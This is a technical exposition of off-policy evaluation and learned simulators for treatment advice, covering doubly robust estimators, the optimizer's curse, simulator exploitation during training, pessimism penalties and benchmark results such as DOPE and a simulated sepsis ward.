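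In an invented example, doctors gave drug A to a random fifth of 1,000 patients, and a new policy would give it to all of them. On drug A, half the patients have a 90% chance of recovery and the other half have a 10% chance, and the records show which half each patient belongs to. The true value of the policy is a 50% recovery rate. The simulator predicts 100% and 20% for the two halves, which is 10 points too high for everyone.

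| Estimator | Average answer (truth: 50%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 60% | 1.3 points |
| Importance weighting | 50% | 4.7 points |
| Doubly robust | 50% | 2.5 points |

The direct method has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is biased. The doubly robust estimator removes the bias by adding a correction based on the fifth of patients who received drug A. They did 10 points worse than predicted on average, and each has a weight of 5, so the correction is −10 points. The doubly robust estimator is less noisy than plain weighting because its weights multiply the simulator's errors, which are mostly smaller than the outcomes. The simulator's constant 10-point error barely increases the standard error, which is 2.55 points here and would be 2.47 with a perfect simulator.

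If the probabilities assigned to past doctors' choices are right, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased whatever the simulator predicts. Averaged over those choices, $\rho\,\hat R(s,a)$ equals $\hat V(s)$, so the predictions cancel and leave the average of $\rho\,r$, which is the importance-weighting estimate. If the probabilities are wrong but the simulator is right, the prediction errors $r - \hat R(s,a)$ average zero for each state and action, so weighting them adds no bias. The estimate is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right.

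If both are wrong, the estimator usually is too. With confounding, its correction can even make a correct simulator's prediction wrong. In world 1 of the earlier two-worlds example, the correction would lower a correct prediction of 75% survival on treatment to 60%.

Jiang and Li also require that the cases supplying the correction not be the ones used to fit the simulator or choose the policy. Otherwise the simulator will look more accurate than it is, because it was fitted to those outcomes. Splitting the records in two solves this, and the halves can then swap roles so that no data is wasted.

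Jiang and Li also introduced a version for several steps. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote it in a form that reads, for one patient,

$$\hat V_0(s_0) + \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \rho_{0:h}\,\Big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $\rho_{0:h}$ is the product of the weights up to step $h$. Each bracket measures how much better or worse that step turned out than predicted. If a patient earns today's expected reward but wakes up tomorrow in a much worse state than the simulator predicted, the bracket is negative.

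Long cases remain difficult because these weights are still products. Even a perfect simulator can't predict chance events, so the brackets are rarely zero, and a weight of 800 makes even a small difference large. Jiang and Li prove that in the hardest case, where the analyst assumes nothing about which parts of a patient's history matter, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect simulator.

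Thomas and Brunskill accept some bias to reduce variance. Their method, MAGIC, uses weighted real outcomes for the early steps of a case and the simulator for the later ones. It blends the estimates from several switching points to minimize the estimated squared error. This requires an estimate of the simulator's bias, which MAGIC gets by measuring how far each of those estimates lies outside a confidence interval around the estimate from weighted real outcomes alone. When records are few, the interval is wide and MAGIC misses most of the bias. Thomas and Brunskill chose this deliberately because variance is usually the bigger problem in small samples, but it means MAGIC can rely heavily on a bad simulator when there is little data to reveal its errors.

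### Confidence intervals

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to put a confidence interval around a simulator-based estimate. The simulator is a table of how often each state and action led to each next state. The method uses it to generate artificial sets of records, each the same size as the real one, with actions drawn from the past doctors' policy. It then refits the simulator to each set and evaluates the new policy again. The spread of the resulting estimates shows how much the original estimate could have varied by chance.

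The artificial records have to come from the old policy because the real ones did. If past doctors rarely used drug A, the artificial sets will also contain few patients on A, so estimates of how well A works will vary more from one set to the next.

Given coverage, Wang and colleagues prove that the intervals reach their stated reliability as the number of records grows. The variance of the underlying estimate, multiplied by the number of records, approaches

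$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right)^{2}\text{Var}\big(r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s,a\big)\right],$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of patients who are in state $s$ and receive $a$ at step $h$ under policy $\pi$. So a simulator doesn't remove the need for coverage, but it makes the need much less severe. Take the doctors who agree with the new policy 80% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that treatment doesn't affect which states patients pass through. The average squared ratio is then 1.25 at every step, compared with about 800 for the product of thirty weights. The simulator gains this advantage by joining one patient's first day to another patient's second. That is legitimate only if the recorded state includes everything from the past that affects the future.

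With few records, the intervals can be much too narrow. In a small artificial game about walking along a cliff, 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 recorded games, and 95% of the time with 500. Intervals made by resampling whole recorded games contained it 93% of the time with 50 games, but they were on average more than 900 points wide, in a game where a player loses 50 points for falling off the cliff.

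Wang and colleagues credit Luo, Fan and Wu (2026) with the first intervals that hold for all starting states at once. This matters when scoring individual cases, because about 50 of 1,000 separate 95% intervals will miss the true value. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, construct intervals for records that sometimes list the wrong treatment, for instance because a nurse charted a dose that the patient never received. They use the patient's next state as evidence of which treatment the patient actually received.

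All these intervals measure chance variation under stated assumptions, but not the error from using a simulator of the wrong form. In the drug A example, a 95% interval around the direct method's answer would run from about 57.5% to 62.5%, and more records would only narrow it around 60%.

### When only the ranking matters

A trainer might object that none of this matters much, because an adviser only has to pick the better option. This is partly right. If $b(a)$ is the amount by which the simulator overrates option $a$, then

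$$\text{simulated advantage of A over B} = \text{real advantage} + b(A) - b(B).$$

Suppose a simulator predicts 82% recovery on drug A and 74% on drug B. If both figures are 10 points too high, the real rates are 72% and 64%, and A is still better by 8 points. If only the figure for A is 10 points too high, the real rates are 72% and 74%, and recommending A is wrong. The error may also differ between patients without affecting the choice, as long as it is the same for all of a given patient's options.

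The same holds for whole policies. Lobel and Parr show that using the policy that scores best in the simulator, instead of the one that is really best, loses at most the simulator's overrating of the first policy minus its overrating of the second. Equal errors therefore cancel, but unless they are known to be equal, one has to add the limits on the two errors. At thirty steps with $e = 0.02$, the simple bound then allows a loss of up to 17.4 out of 30. CS 6789 adds that the simulator has to be accurate where the best policy would lead, which nobody knows in advance.

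Errors shared by both predictions matter when someone compares a simulated score with real results. If the simulator's predictions for both drugs are 10 points too high, comparing the simulated 82% on drug A with the real 64% on drug B gives an advantage of 18 points instead of 8. A hospital could easily make this mistake by comparing an adviser's simulated recovery rate with its own recorded rate. Running both policies in the simulator avoids the problem because the shared error cancels.

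However, there is often little reason to expect equal errors. As the previous section explained, a simulator is likely to be less accurate on options that doctors rarely use. Different policies also lead patients into different states over several steps. A simulator that is too optimistic about intensive care will overrate every policy that sends more patients there, even if it predicts the effect of each drug correctly.

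## How optimizing advice against a simulator selects its errors

When a simulator overrates some options more than others, the option with the highest score is likely to be one of the overrated ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value. It can happen without anyone intending it. Even if every estimate is right on average, the winning estimate is too high on average, because an overestimated option is more likely to win.

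Suppose a simulator scores 100 options. Their real values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

$$\text{top score} \approx 2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{share of it that is error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

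| Standard deviation of the error | Top score | Error in it | Real value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the simulator's error doubles from 1 to 2, the top score rises by more than half while the real value of the chosen option falls by more than a third, so a trainer who sees only the scores would prefer the less accurate simulator.

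The effect is weaker when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, give results for three options whose real values are evenly spaced. When the values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When neighboring values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54. When they are three apart, it is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

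An analyst who knows how large the errors tend to be can shrink the scores towards the mean. With $\sigma = 1$, halving every score gives the top option 1.8, which is its expected real value. This corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinkage can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 1.6. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta. For untaken options, though, the analyst often can't tell from the records how large the errors are.

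### From picking to training

A hospital that uses a simulator to pick from a list of 100 treatment plans can select only among the errors in the simulator's scores for those plans. Training an adviser searches much more widely. The adviser tries options in a huge number of simulated cases, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including combinations that nobody would have put on a list. When a case involves several decisions, the adviser also influences which situations come up next, so it can raise its score by steering simulated patients towards a ward where the simulator predicts overly good outcomes. *Simulator exploitation* means choosing advice because the simulator overrates it, not because it is good, and it can happen even if the adviser has no information that the simulator is wrong.

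Optimization selects a simulator's errors only if they persist. Noise that changes from run to run mostly averages out. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much of this noise a standard training method can tolerate, since noisy rewards often take fewer resources to obtain. But an error that recurs whenever the adviser gives the same advice in the same situation affects training just as a real benefit would.

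*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a simulator must rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. A simulator therefore cannot miss some differences between policies and detect others without also reversing at least one. The proof assumes that the adviser can vary its policy continuously and that the number of situations and options is finite. If some small change to a policy raises its simulated value and lowers its real one, the policies before and after the change are ranked in the wrong order. Such changes are absent only if both values rise in the same directions everywhere, and then the rankings agree completely. The result also holds among policies close to the best.

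This proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal could be tiny. The same paper therefore asks when simulator and reality can disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the simulator's one-step error is at most $\delta$ in total variation, such a disagreement is impossible up to an effective horizon of

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

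steps. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is one step's full reward, $H$ is about 8. Cutting the error to 0.002 extends it only to about 23, so a simulator ten times as accurate is safe for a case about three times as long.

### How drift feeds on itself

An invented example shows how exploitation develops during training. Doctors give a drug in doses of 1 to 3 units. The real recovery rate at dose $d$ is $50 + 10d - d^2$ percent, which peaks at 5 units. The simulator fits a straight line to the recovery rates recorded at the doses doctors gave.

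| Dose | Simulated recovery | Real recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 66% |
| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 83% | 75% |
| 7 | 95% | 71% |

In the records, patients on higher doses do better, so training rightly moves the adviser towards 3 units. The next update moves it past 3, where there are no recorded patients to correct the simulator's line. The simulator's overestimate grows with the dose, which raises the score, so training increases the dose again. At 7 units the simulator overestimates recovery by 24 points, and patients do no better than they did on 3.

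The loop amplifies only errors that overrate the adviser's recommendations. If the simulator had underrated high doses, the adviser would have avoided recommending them. Patients could then miss out on a better treatment, but the error would not grow with further training.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots that learn inside a video model. As the robot's policy changes, its actions drift away from the model's training data. The model may then show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, and training rewards that grasp.

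How bad this gets depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, a wider search still helps. Choosing the highest-scoring of a million options instead of 100, with $\sigma = 1$, raises the real value of the choice from 1.8 to 3.4. With *heavy-tailed* errors, widening the search past a certain point makes the advice worse. Suppose one option in a thousand is overrated by more than 10 and one in a million by more than 100 (formally, the chance of an overestimate above $x$ is $1/x^3$). The highest score among a million options is then typically a little over 100, and almost all of that is error. The real value of that option is about 0.04 on average, hardly better than an option picked at random.

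Some outcomes are bounded, which limits how far a simulator can overstate them. For example, it can't overstate a recovery rate of 70% by more than 30 points. But if many bad options reach a simulated 100%, the score no longer separates them from the good ones.

### Simulated and real results in experiments

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested this with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They fitted a learned world model to recordings of an expert walking policy and trained new policies entirely inside it. The training reward included a penalty for going where the model was uncertain, and they varied the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. They tracked the simulated reward during training and tested the finished policies outside the model. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the simulated reward was high, but the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk at all.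 With $\lambda$ at 2.0 or above, the policies were too cautious to learn much, and an intermediate value worked best.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) had to reimplement this method for *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* because the published code covered only online training, in which the robot keeps collecting new data. They tested in a physics simulator, and they too found that a stronger penalty closed the gap between the reward inside the learned model and outside it. A penalty can close this gap just by lowering the simulated reward, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better policy.

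A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an adviser can exploit it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* compares ordinary fitting with a method that repeatedly collects data where the simulator is most exploitable. On a pendulum task, the second method had a higher average prediction error than ordinary fitting (0.076 versus 0.055) but a lower error in the most sensitive situations (0.081 versus 0.178). In a separate experiment, each method built a simulator from a million steps in the true environment, and a new policy then learned only in that simulator. Policies trained in the ordinary simulator failed in three of four control tasks, while those trained in the other simulator came close to the best possible result in all four.

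Exploitation doesn't always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and finds only small differences. The paper tentatively explains that its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step, so errors have little time to grow.

### Penalties for disagreement

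The penalty in the ANYmal experiment goes back to two methods from 2020. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MOPO trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the simulator's uncertainty about option $a$ in situation $s$. MOReL instead changes the simulator so that leaving well-recorded territory leads to a bad outcome. Both are forms of *pessimism*, meaning that they assume the worse where the data are thin.

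The usual measure of $u$ is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models fitted to different resamples of the same records. Say five models predict recovery rates of 95, 90, 85, 70 and 60% for a rare drug, and between 72 and 76% for a common one. The averages are 80% and 74%, with standard deviations of 13 and 1.4 points. Without a penalty, the rare drug scores higher. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 67%, below the common drug's score of about 73%.

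In the ANYmal recordings, disagreement rose and fell with the model's actual error, so it was a useful warning. But the right penalty strength is hard to find. If the trainer in the drug example subtracts half a standard deviation instead of a whole one, the two drugs get almost the same score. Li and colleagues could tell which strength worked because they tested the policies outside the model, which a trainer with only hospital records can't do.

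Pessimism can also exclude good advice. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, point out that avoiding uncertain regions limits generalization, which is the reason for using a learned model. A pessimistic adviser would reject a good but rare treatment along with the bad ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble's predictions can combine uncertainty from limited data with the ordinary randomness of outcomes. A penalty based on that mixture discourages treatments whose results vary from patient to patient, even if doctors understand those treatments well.

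### Why a whole ensemble can be wrong

Disagreement among ensemble members shows how much their predictions would change if the records had come out slightly differently by chance. It doesn't reveal an error that every member learned from the same records.

In the earlier two-worlds example, where severity is missing from the records, every member of an ensemble trained on 10,000 patients would predict about 60% survival with treatment and 80% without. The members would typically differ by less than one point. In world 1, the correct figures are 75% and 55%, so the ensemble is 40 points wrong about the effect of treatment, yet the penalty is close to zero. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the members agree even more closely.

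Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, describe a self-driving car that accelerates near the start of a trip and brakes near the end. A model trained on such trips may associate braking with being further along the road, and so predict that braking moves the car forward. They argue that ensembles remain vulnerable to this error. The car's position is in the data, so a better-designed model can separate its effect from that of the brakes. This makes the case easier than the hospital one, where the doctor saw a symptom that nobody recorded and no model design can separate out its effect.

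Records from the wrong system can cause a similar failure. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied robot tasks with 200 recorded steps from a mismatched source for each step from the system of interest. MOPO did badly when it learned from the combined records, because its model came to resemble the source. A disagreement penalty probably offers little protection here, since the models in the ensemble have enough source data to agree with each other even when they are wrong about the system of interest.

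A trainer could build the ensemble from different assumptions instead of different resamples. One member might assume that the untreated patients were healthier to begin with, by as much as in world 1, and another might assume that they were not. The first would estimate the effect of treatment at +20 points and the second at −20, and the trainer could base a penalty on that disagreement. This would protect only against hidden factors that someone had thought to include.

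### Staying close to past practice

Another defence restricts what the adviser may recommend. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) first train a model to imitate the recorded actions. To make a decision, their method draws several short sequences of actions from this model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It needs no uncertainty penalty, which they say might require tuning for each task. The simulator predicts the result of each whole sequence at once, so errors can build up over fewer steps.

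The number of candidates limits how far the advice can drift. If the method draws eight, and the imitation is accurate, then an option that doctors choose once in 1,000 cases comes up in at most eight in 1,000. The limit applies to each decision separately, however. Over ten decisions, a course of treatment can become up to $8^{10}$, or about a billion, times as common as it was in the records. (Virtual Taobao, a simulator of online shoppers that a later section covers, also constrained its policy.)

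An adviser restricted to existing practice can't recommend anything much better than the best of that practice. The restriction also doesn't help with confounding. Both options in the two-worlds example are common practice, so the restriction allows both, and an adviser that chooses between them by simulated score still gets world 1 wrong.

### A separate simulator for scoring

A trainer can also fit one simulator to half of the records, optimize the advice against it, and score the result with a second simulator fitted to the other half. In the example with 100 options and $\sigma = 1$, the winner scores 3.5 on the first simulator. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, the same option scores 1.8 on the second on average, which is its real value. The second score removes the inflation that came from choosing, though it doesn't improve the choice.

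It is hard to make the two simulators' errors independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score averages 3.2 and most of the inflation remains. Splitting the records makes chance errors independent, but not errors from confounding or from a shared mistake in how the simulators work. A later section describes a two-checkpoint test in EHR-MPC, a study built on hospital records.

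The second simulator also becomes less useful as a check the more it is used. A trainer who saves 100 versions of the adviser and keeps the one with the best score from the second simulator has started to optimize against that score too. *DRILL* (2026) adjusts a learned model so that a policy trained in it does well in the environment where the policy will be used, rather than using the model to evaluate its own results. This gives a much better test, but it requires outcomes from that environment, and a trainer with only old records has none for the new advice.

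### Refitting on new data

Refitting the simulator counters this loop by adding data where coverage runs out. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's results back into the simulator because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy reaches. In the dose example, results from a few real patients on 5 units would show that the straight line was too optimistic.

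In medicine, collecting the new data means treating patients according to the doubtful advice. If doctors follow the advice only when it seems suitable to them, the new records are confounded like the old ones. Choosing options at random, the subject of a later section, avoids this confounding and can also remove the incentive to exploit the simulator.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the simulator without new real-world data by having a person pick the more realistic of two simulated runs. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which run is better might prefer one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. In their experiments, a program with access to the true rules stood in for the person. On small mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% when the method concentrated on situations where an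 ensemble's predictions differed, and to 93.2% when it did not. A person can easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but not a simulator in which patients recover slightly too often on drug A, because each simulated recovery looks realistic.

### When optimization helps anyway

Optimizing against an imperfect simulator can still be useful. Even in the worst row of the first table, where four-fifths of the top score is error, the chosen option is 1.1 standard deviations better than average. Training can also improve results by a wide margin. Jiang and colleagues started with a robot policy that had learned by imitation and gave each training method the same 2,500 runs in LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks that served as the real environment.

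| Training method | Success over all tasks | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Further training directly on the tasks | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Training in a learned simulator (WMPO) | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| Training in a learned simulator, refitted once (WoVR) | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Both simulators beat direct training because they made more use of the limited real data. The fixed one did not improve results on long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. WoVR used 1,500 of its runs to fit the first version of the simulator and the other 1,000 to refit it after the policy had changed. It also used a better video model and started many simulated runs close to the difficult moments of a task, so its advantage can't be credited to refitting alone.

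The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites another success, World-Gymnast, in which training inside a learned video model improved robot policies more than training in conventional simulators did. The survey still recommends checking that policies rank in the same order in a simulator as on the real system.

These successes come from tasks where researchers can run a new policy and see whether it works. Short simulated runs, starting points taken from real cases, and fresh data from the changed policy all helped. An adviser on single treatment decisions that chooses among options doctors often use, for reasons they record, meets some of these conditions, but one that plans months of unusual treatment from old records meets almost none.

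A trainer can also stop early. In the dose example, real recovery rises from 71% to 75% as the dose goes from 3 to 5 units, then falls. But the simulated rate keeps rising by six points per unit, so the trainer can't tell from it when to stop.

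## Tests in artificial environments where the true answer is known

A trainer who has only hospital records can't find out how far a simulator's scores were from the truth. Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the hospital with a software environment they build themselves. They let one policy act in it and record the results. An estimator uses only these records to predict how well other policies would do. The researchers then run those policies in the environment and compare the results with the predictions.

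These tests often involve two programs that could both be called simulators. Here, "environment" means the program that stands in for the real world, and "simulator" means the learned world model that researchers fit to records from the environment.

### Measuring the quality of a score

*Absolute error* is the distance between a policy's estimated and true values, usually averaged over several policies. *Rank correlation* measures whether the estimates put the policies in the right order. With $n$ policies and no ties, Spearman's version is

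$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a policy's rank by estimated value and its rank by true value. It is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Regret* is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest score.

An invented example with four policies shows how much these measures can disagree.

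| | True recovery rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 70% | 85% | 68% |
| Policy Q | 66% | 81% | 66% |
| Policy R | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Policy S | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| **Average absolute error** | | 15 points | 6 points |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1 | −0.2 |
| **Regret** | | 0 | 20 points |

Simulator 2 has the smaller average error but gives the worst policy the highest score, because its one large mistake is an overestimate. A hospital that tried Simulator 2's two top-scoring policies on real patients would still find that P is better than S. Researchers therefore also report *regret@k*, which compares the best policy overall with the best of the $k$ highest-scoring ones. Regret matters most when choosing an adviser, while absolute error matters most when comparing simulated results with real ones.

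### Large comparisons

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small graphs with a few steps to an Atari game with 1,000. They ran each policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated every experiment ten times. No method was consistently best. Even the most successful one, a version of MAGIC, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions.

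Learned simulators were often among the worst of the methods that predict outcomes directly. They did well when the environment had few states and there were plenty of records, but poorly when the state was an image. *Fitted Q evaluation* usually did better. It learns a function that predicts the total future reward of taking an option in a given state. It fits this function repeatedly, each time to the recorded reward plus the previous version's prediction for the next recorded state. It therefore never has to predict the next state, a task that Voloshin and colleagues consider more prone to small errors than predicting the total future reward.

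A large difference between the old and new policies could reduce the accuracy of the estimates more than a long case did. In one comparison, lengthening the case made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In the Atari game, none of the direct methods convincingly beat averaging the old policy's results.

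*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test called DOPE, whose tasks mostly involve simulated robots that walk, handle objects or navigate mazes. Each task comes with a set of records and 10 to 96 policies to evaluate. Fu and colleagues ran every policy at least 1,000 times to establish its true value. The data in one half of the benchmark are favourable because the records cover many situations and the policies were trained on those same records. In the other half, some records come from random movements or a few human demonstrations, and the policies were trained elsewhere, so they may act quite differently from the behaviour in the records.

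*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) reports that fitted Q evaluation gave the most consistent results on DOPE, while learned simulators and importance weighting varied more from task to task. DOPE puts weighting at a disadvantage because it does not provide the old policy's action probabilities, so the estimator has to infer them. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reports more accurate weighted and doubly robust estimates than in DOPE. Having to infer the probabilities is realistic when doctors made the decisions, but unnecessarily hard when a program made them and logged the probabilities.

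A better simulator can change the ranking of methods. Standard learned simulators predict each number in the next state independently of the others. For a patient, such a simulator could predict plausible ranges for blood pressure and heart rate but draw combinations that never occur together. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator that predicts the numbers one at a time, each depending on those already drawn. On nine tasks from the favourable half of DOPE, this simulator beat the other methods on absolute error, rank correlation and regret.

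Zhang and colleagues also fitted 96 simulators to each of four tasks and found that those that predicted held-out steps well generally evaluated policies accurately too. This encouraging result depends on the kind of environment. They describe fully observed physics environments as deterministic, which means hidden factors can't bias a simulator. A good held-out score is therefore much more informative in these environments than it would be for hospital records.

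In DOPE's maze data, a planning program used a history of the waypoints the robot had reached to plan the rest of the route. The recorded state doesn't include this history. But the history affected only which action the robot took, not where the action moved it, so it was not a confounder. Voloshin and colleagues included an environment that hides part of the state, but they list confounding among the practical problems that the field had overlooked.

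### Newer tests of the same kind

Researchers still test learned world models much as they did in 2021, though the models themselves have changed a lot. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses DOPE's measures and five of its methods for comparison. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates a simulator based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, on ten policies per task, and still runs each policy to get the true answer.

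*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) varies how extreme the rewards can be. In 400 repeated trials with heavy-tailed rewards, a method that learns the whole distribution of outcomes always gave an estimate between −0.2 and 0.2. A method that learns only the average, by minimizing squared error, gave many estimates outside that range. The difference matters for outcomes such as hospital costs, where a few patients can account for much of the total.

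Results like these can also depend on how the researchers configured each method. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021) point out that almost all papers test an estimator with one group of settings and one new policy. They propose varying the settings, policies and random seeds, and looking at the full spread of errors, including the worst cases. This is especially useful for advice that was not taken, because an analyst who never learns the true answer can't tell which settings work best.

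### Simulated patients

Tang and Wiens tested estimators on a simulated sepsis ward. Each patient has a diabetes status and four vital signs, and at each step the policy chooses any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home once all vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death.

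They recorded 10,000 simulated patients who received treatments at random, and used another 10,000 to train 96 candidate policies. They repeated this ten times.

| Method | Average rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Importance weighting | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |

The learned simulator gave almost every policy a score near zero and consistently underestimated the policies' values. This may be because it predicted the average change in a patient's state instead of drawing a random next state. Its simulated patients may therefore have rarely reached the discharge or death that determines the reward. Tang and Wiens did not try more sophisticated simulators, so the result doesn't show that all simulators rank treatment policies badly.

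The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combined, and the policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best policy, on a scale from −1 to +1. Every method's top five nearly always included a policy close to the best. That would be good enough for a hospital that could try five policies on real patients, but not for one that had to use the top-ranked policy without trying others.

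Fitted Q evaluation takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of fits for every policy. With 20 rounds per policy, 96 policies require 1,920 fits, whereas a simulator is fitted only once. The difference is even larger during training, when the adviser's policy keeps changing. Tang and Wiens reduced the computation by using importance weighting to select 24 candidates and fitted Q evaluation to rank them. With at least 1,000 recorded patients, this worked about as well as using fitted Q evaluation on all 96.

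The simulated ward was an unusually favourable place to test an estimator. Treatment was random, which rules out confounding and gives excellent coverage, and the records contained the patient's full state, with no missing or wrong measurements. When Tang and Wiens instead generated the records with a near-optimal policy that chose treatments at random a tenth of the time, regret generally rose slightly.

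*EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, offers a harder artificial clinic, with short courses of treatment, infrequent rewards, treatments that work differently in different patients, and observations that reveal only part of a patient's condition. Hidden illness doesn't by itself create confounding. If the simulated doctor chooses treatments using only the recorded observations, hidden illness makes outcomes harder to predict but doesn't affect which treatment the doctor chooses among patients with the same recorded history.

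### Adding guesses about untaken options

When few doctors chose an option, an analyst can ask a clinician or a language model to guess how it would have turned out. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) call these guesses *counterfactual annotations* in *CANDOR* and study how to use them when they may be wrong. They start from the doubly robust estimator, which corrects a simulator's prediction with weighted outcomes from real patients. The analyst can add the guesses to the data used to fit the simulator, to the correction, or to both.

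The earlier drug A example shows why it matters whether guessed outcomes are used in the correction. Doctors gave the drug to a random fifth of patients, a new policy would give it to everyone, and the true recovery rate under that policy is 50%. Suppose a language model guesses how all the other patients would have done on drug A, and its guesses are 10 points too high on average. If the analyst uses the guesses only to fit the simulator, the correction still compares the simulator with real patients on drug A, and the estimate averages 50%. If the analyst also uses the guesses in the correction, with the same weight as real outcomes, they make up four-fifths of the drug A outcomes. The estimate then keeps four-fifths of their error and averages 58%.

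Mandyam and colleagues prove that, for single decisions, using the guesses only in the simulator leaves the estimate unbiased, however biased the guesses are. This holds if the old policy's probabilities are known and it sometimes took each option the new policy would take. They tested this on a one-step version of the sepsis ward and on a simulated app that sends people reminders to walk. As the guesses became more biased, using them only in the simulator did at least as well as the best alternatives. Random noise in the guesses mattered much less than bias. The same approach, with 100 guesses from OpenAI's o1 model, had the lowest error on hospital records of potassium treatment.

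The guarantee doesn't hold where guesses would be most useful. If no patient received drug A, there are no real outcomes to correct the simulator with, and the estimate is the average guess, 60%. In the sepsis experiment, three of the six recorded policies never used at least one treatment that the new policy sometimes chose, so good average results there don't show that the method can correct bad guesses about a treatment nobody received.

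Knowing the old policy's probabilities is also a strong requirement. When Mandyam and colleagues deliberately used wrong probabilities, the estimator became biased. The recorded sepsis policies chose treatments with fixed probabilities regardless of the patient's condition, so the data had no confounding.

### Beyond the artificial environment

Failure in these environments is more informative than success. If a simulator ranks policies poorly after learning from the complete records of 10,000 randomly treated patients, there is little reason to trust the same method with fewer patients, missing measurements and doctors who act on information they didn't record. Ranking policies well under the easier conditions doesn't show that the method will work under the harder ones.

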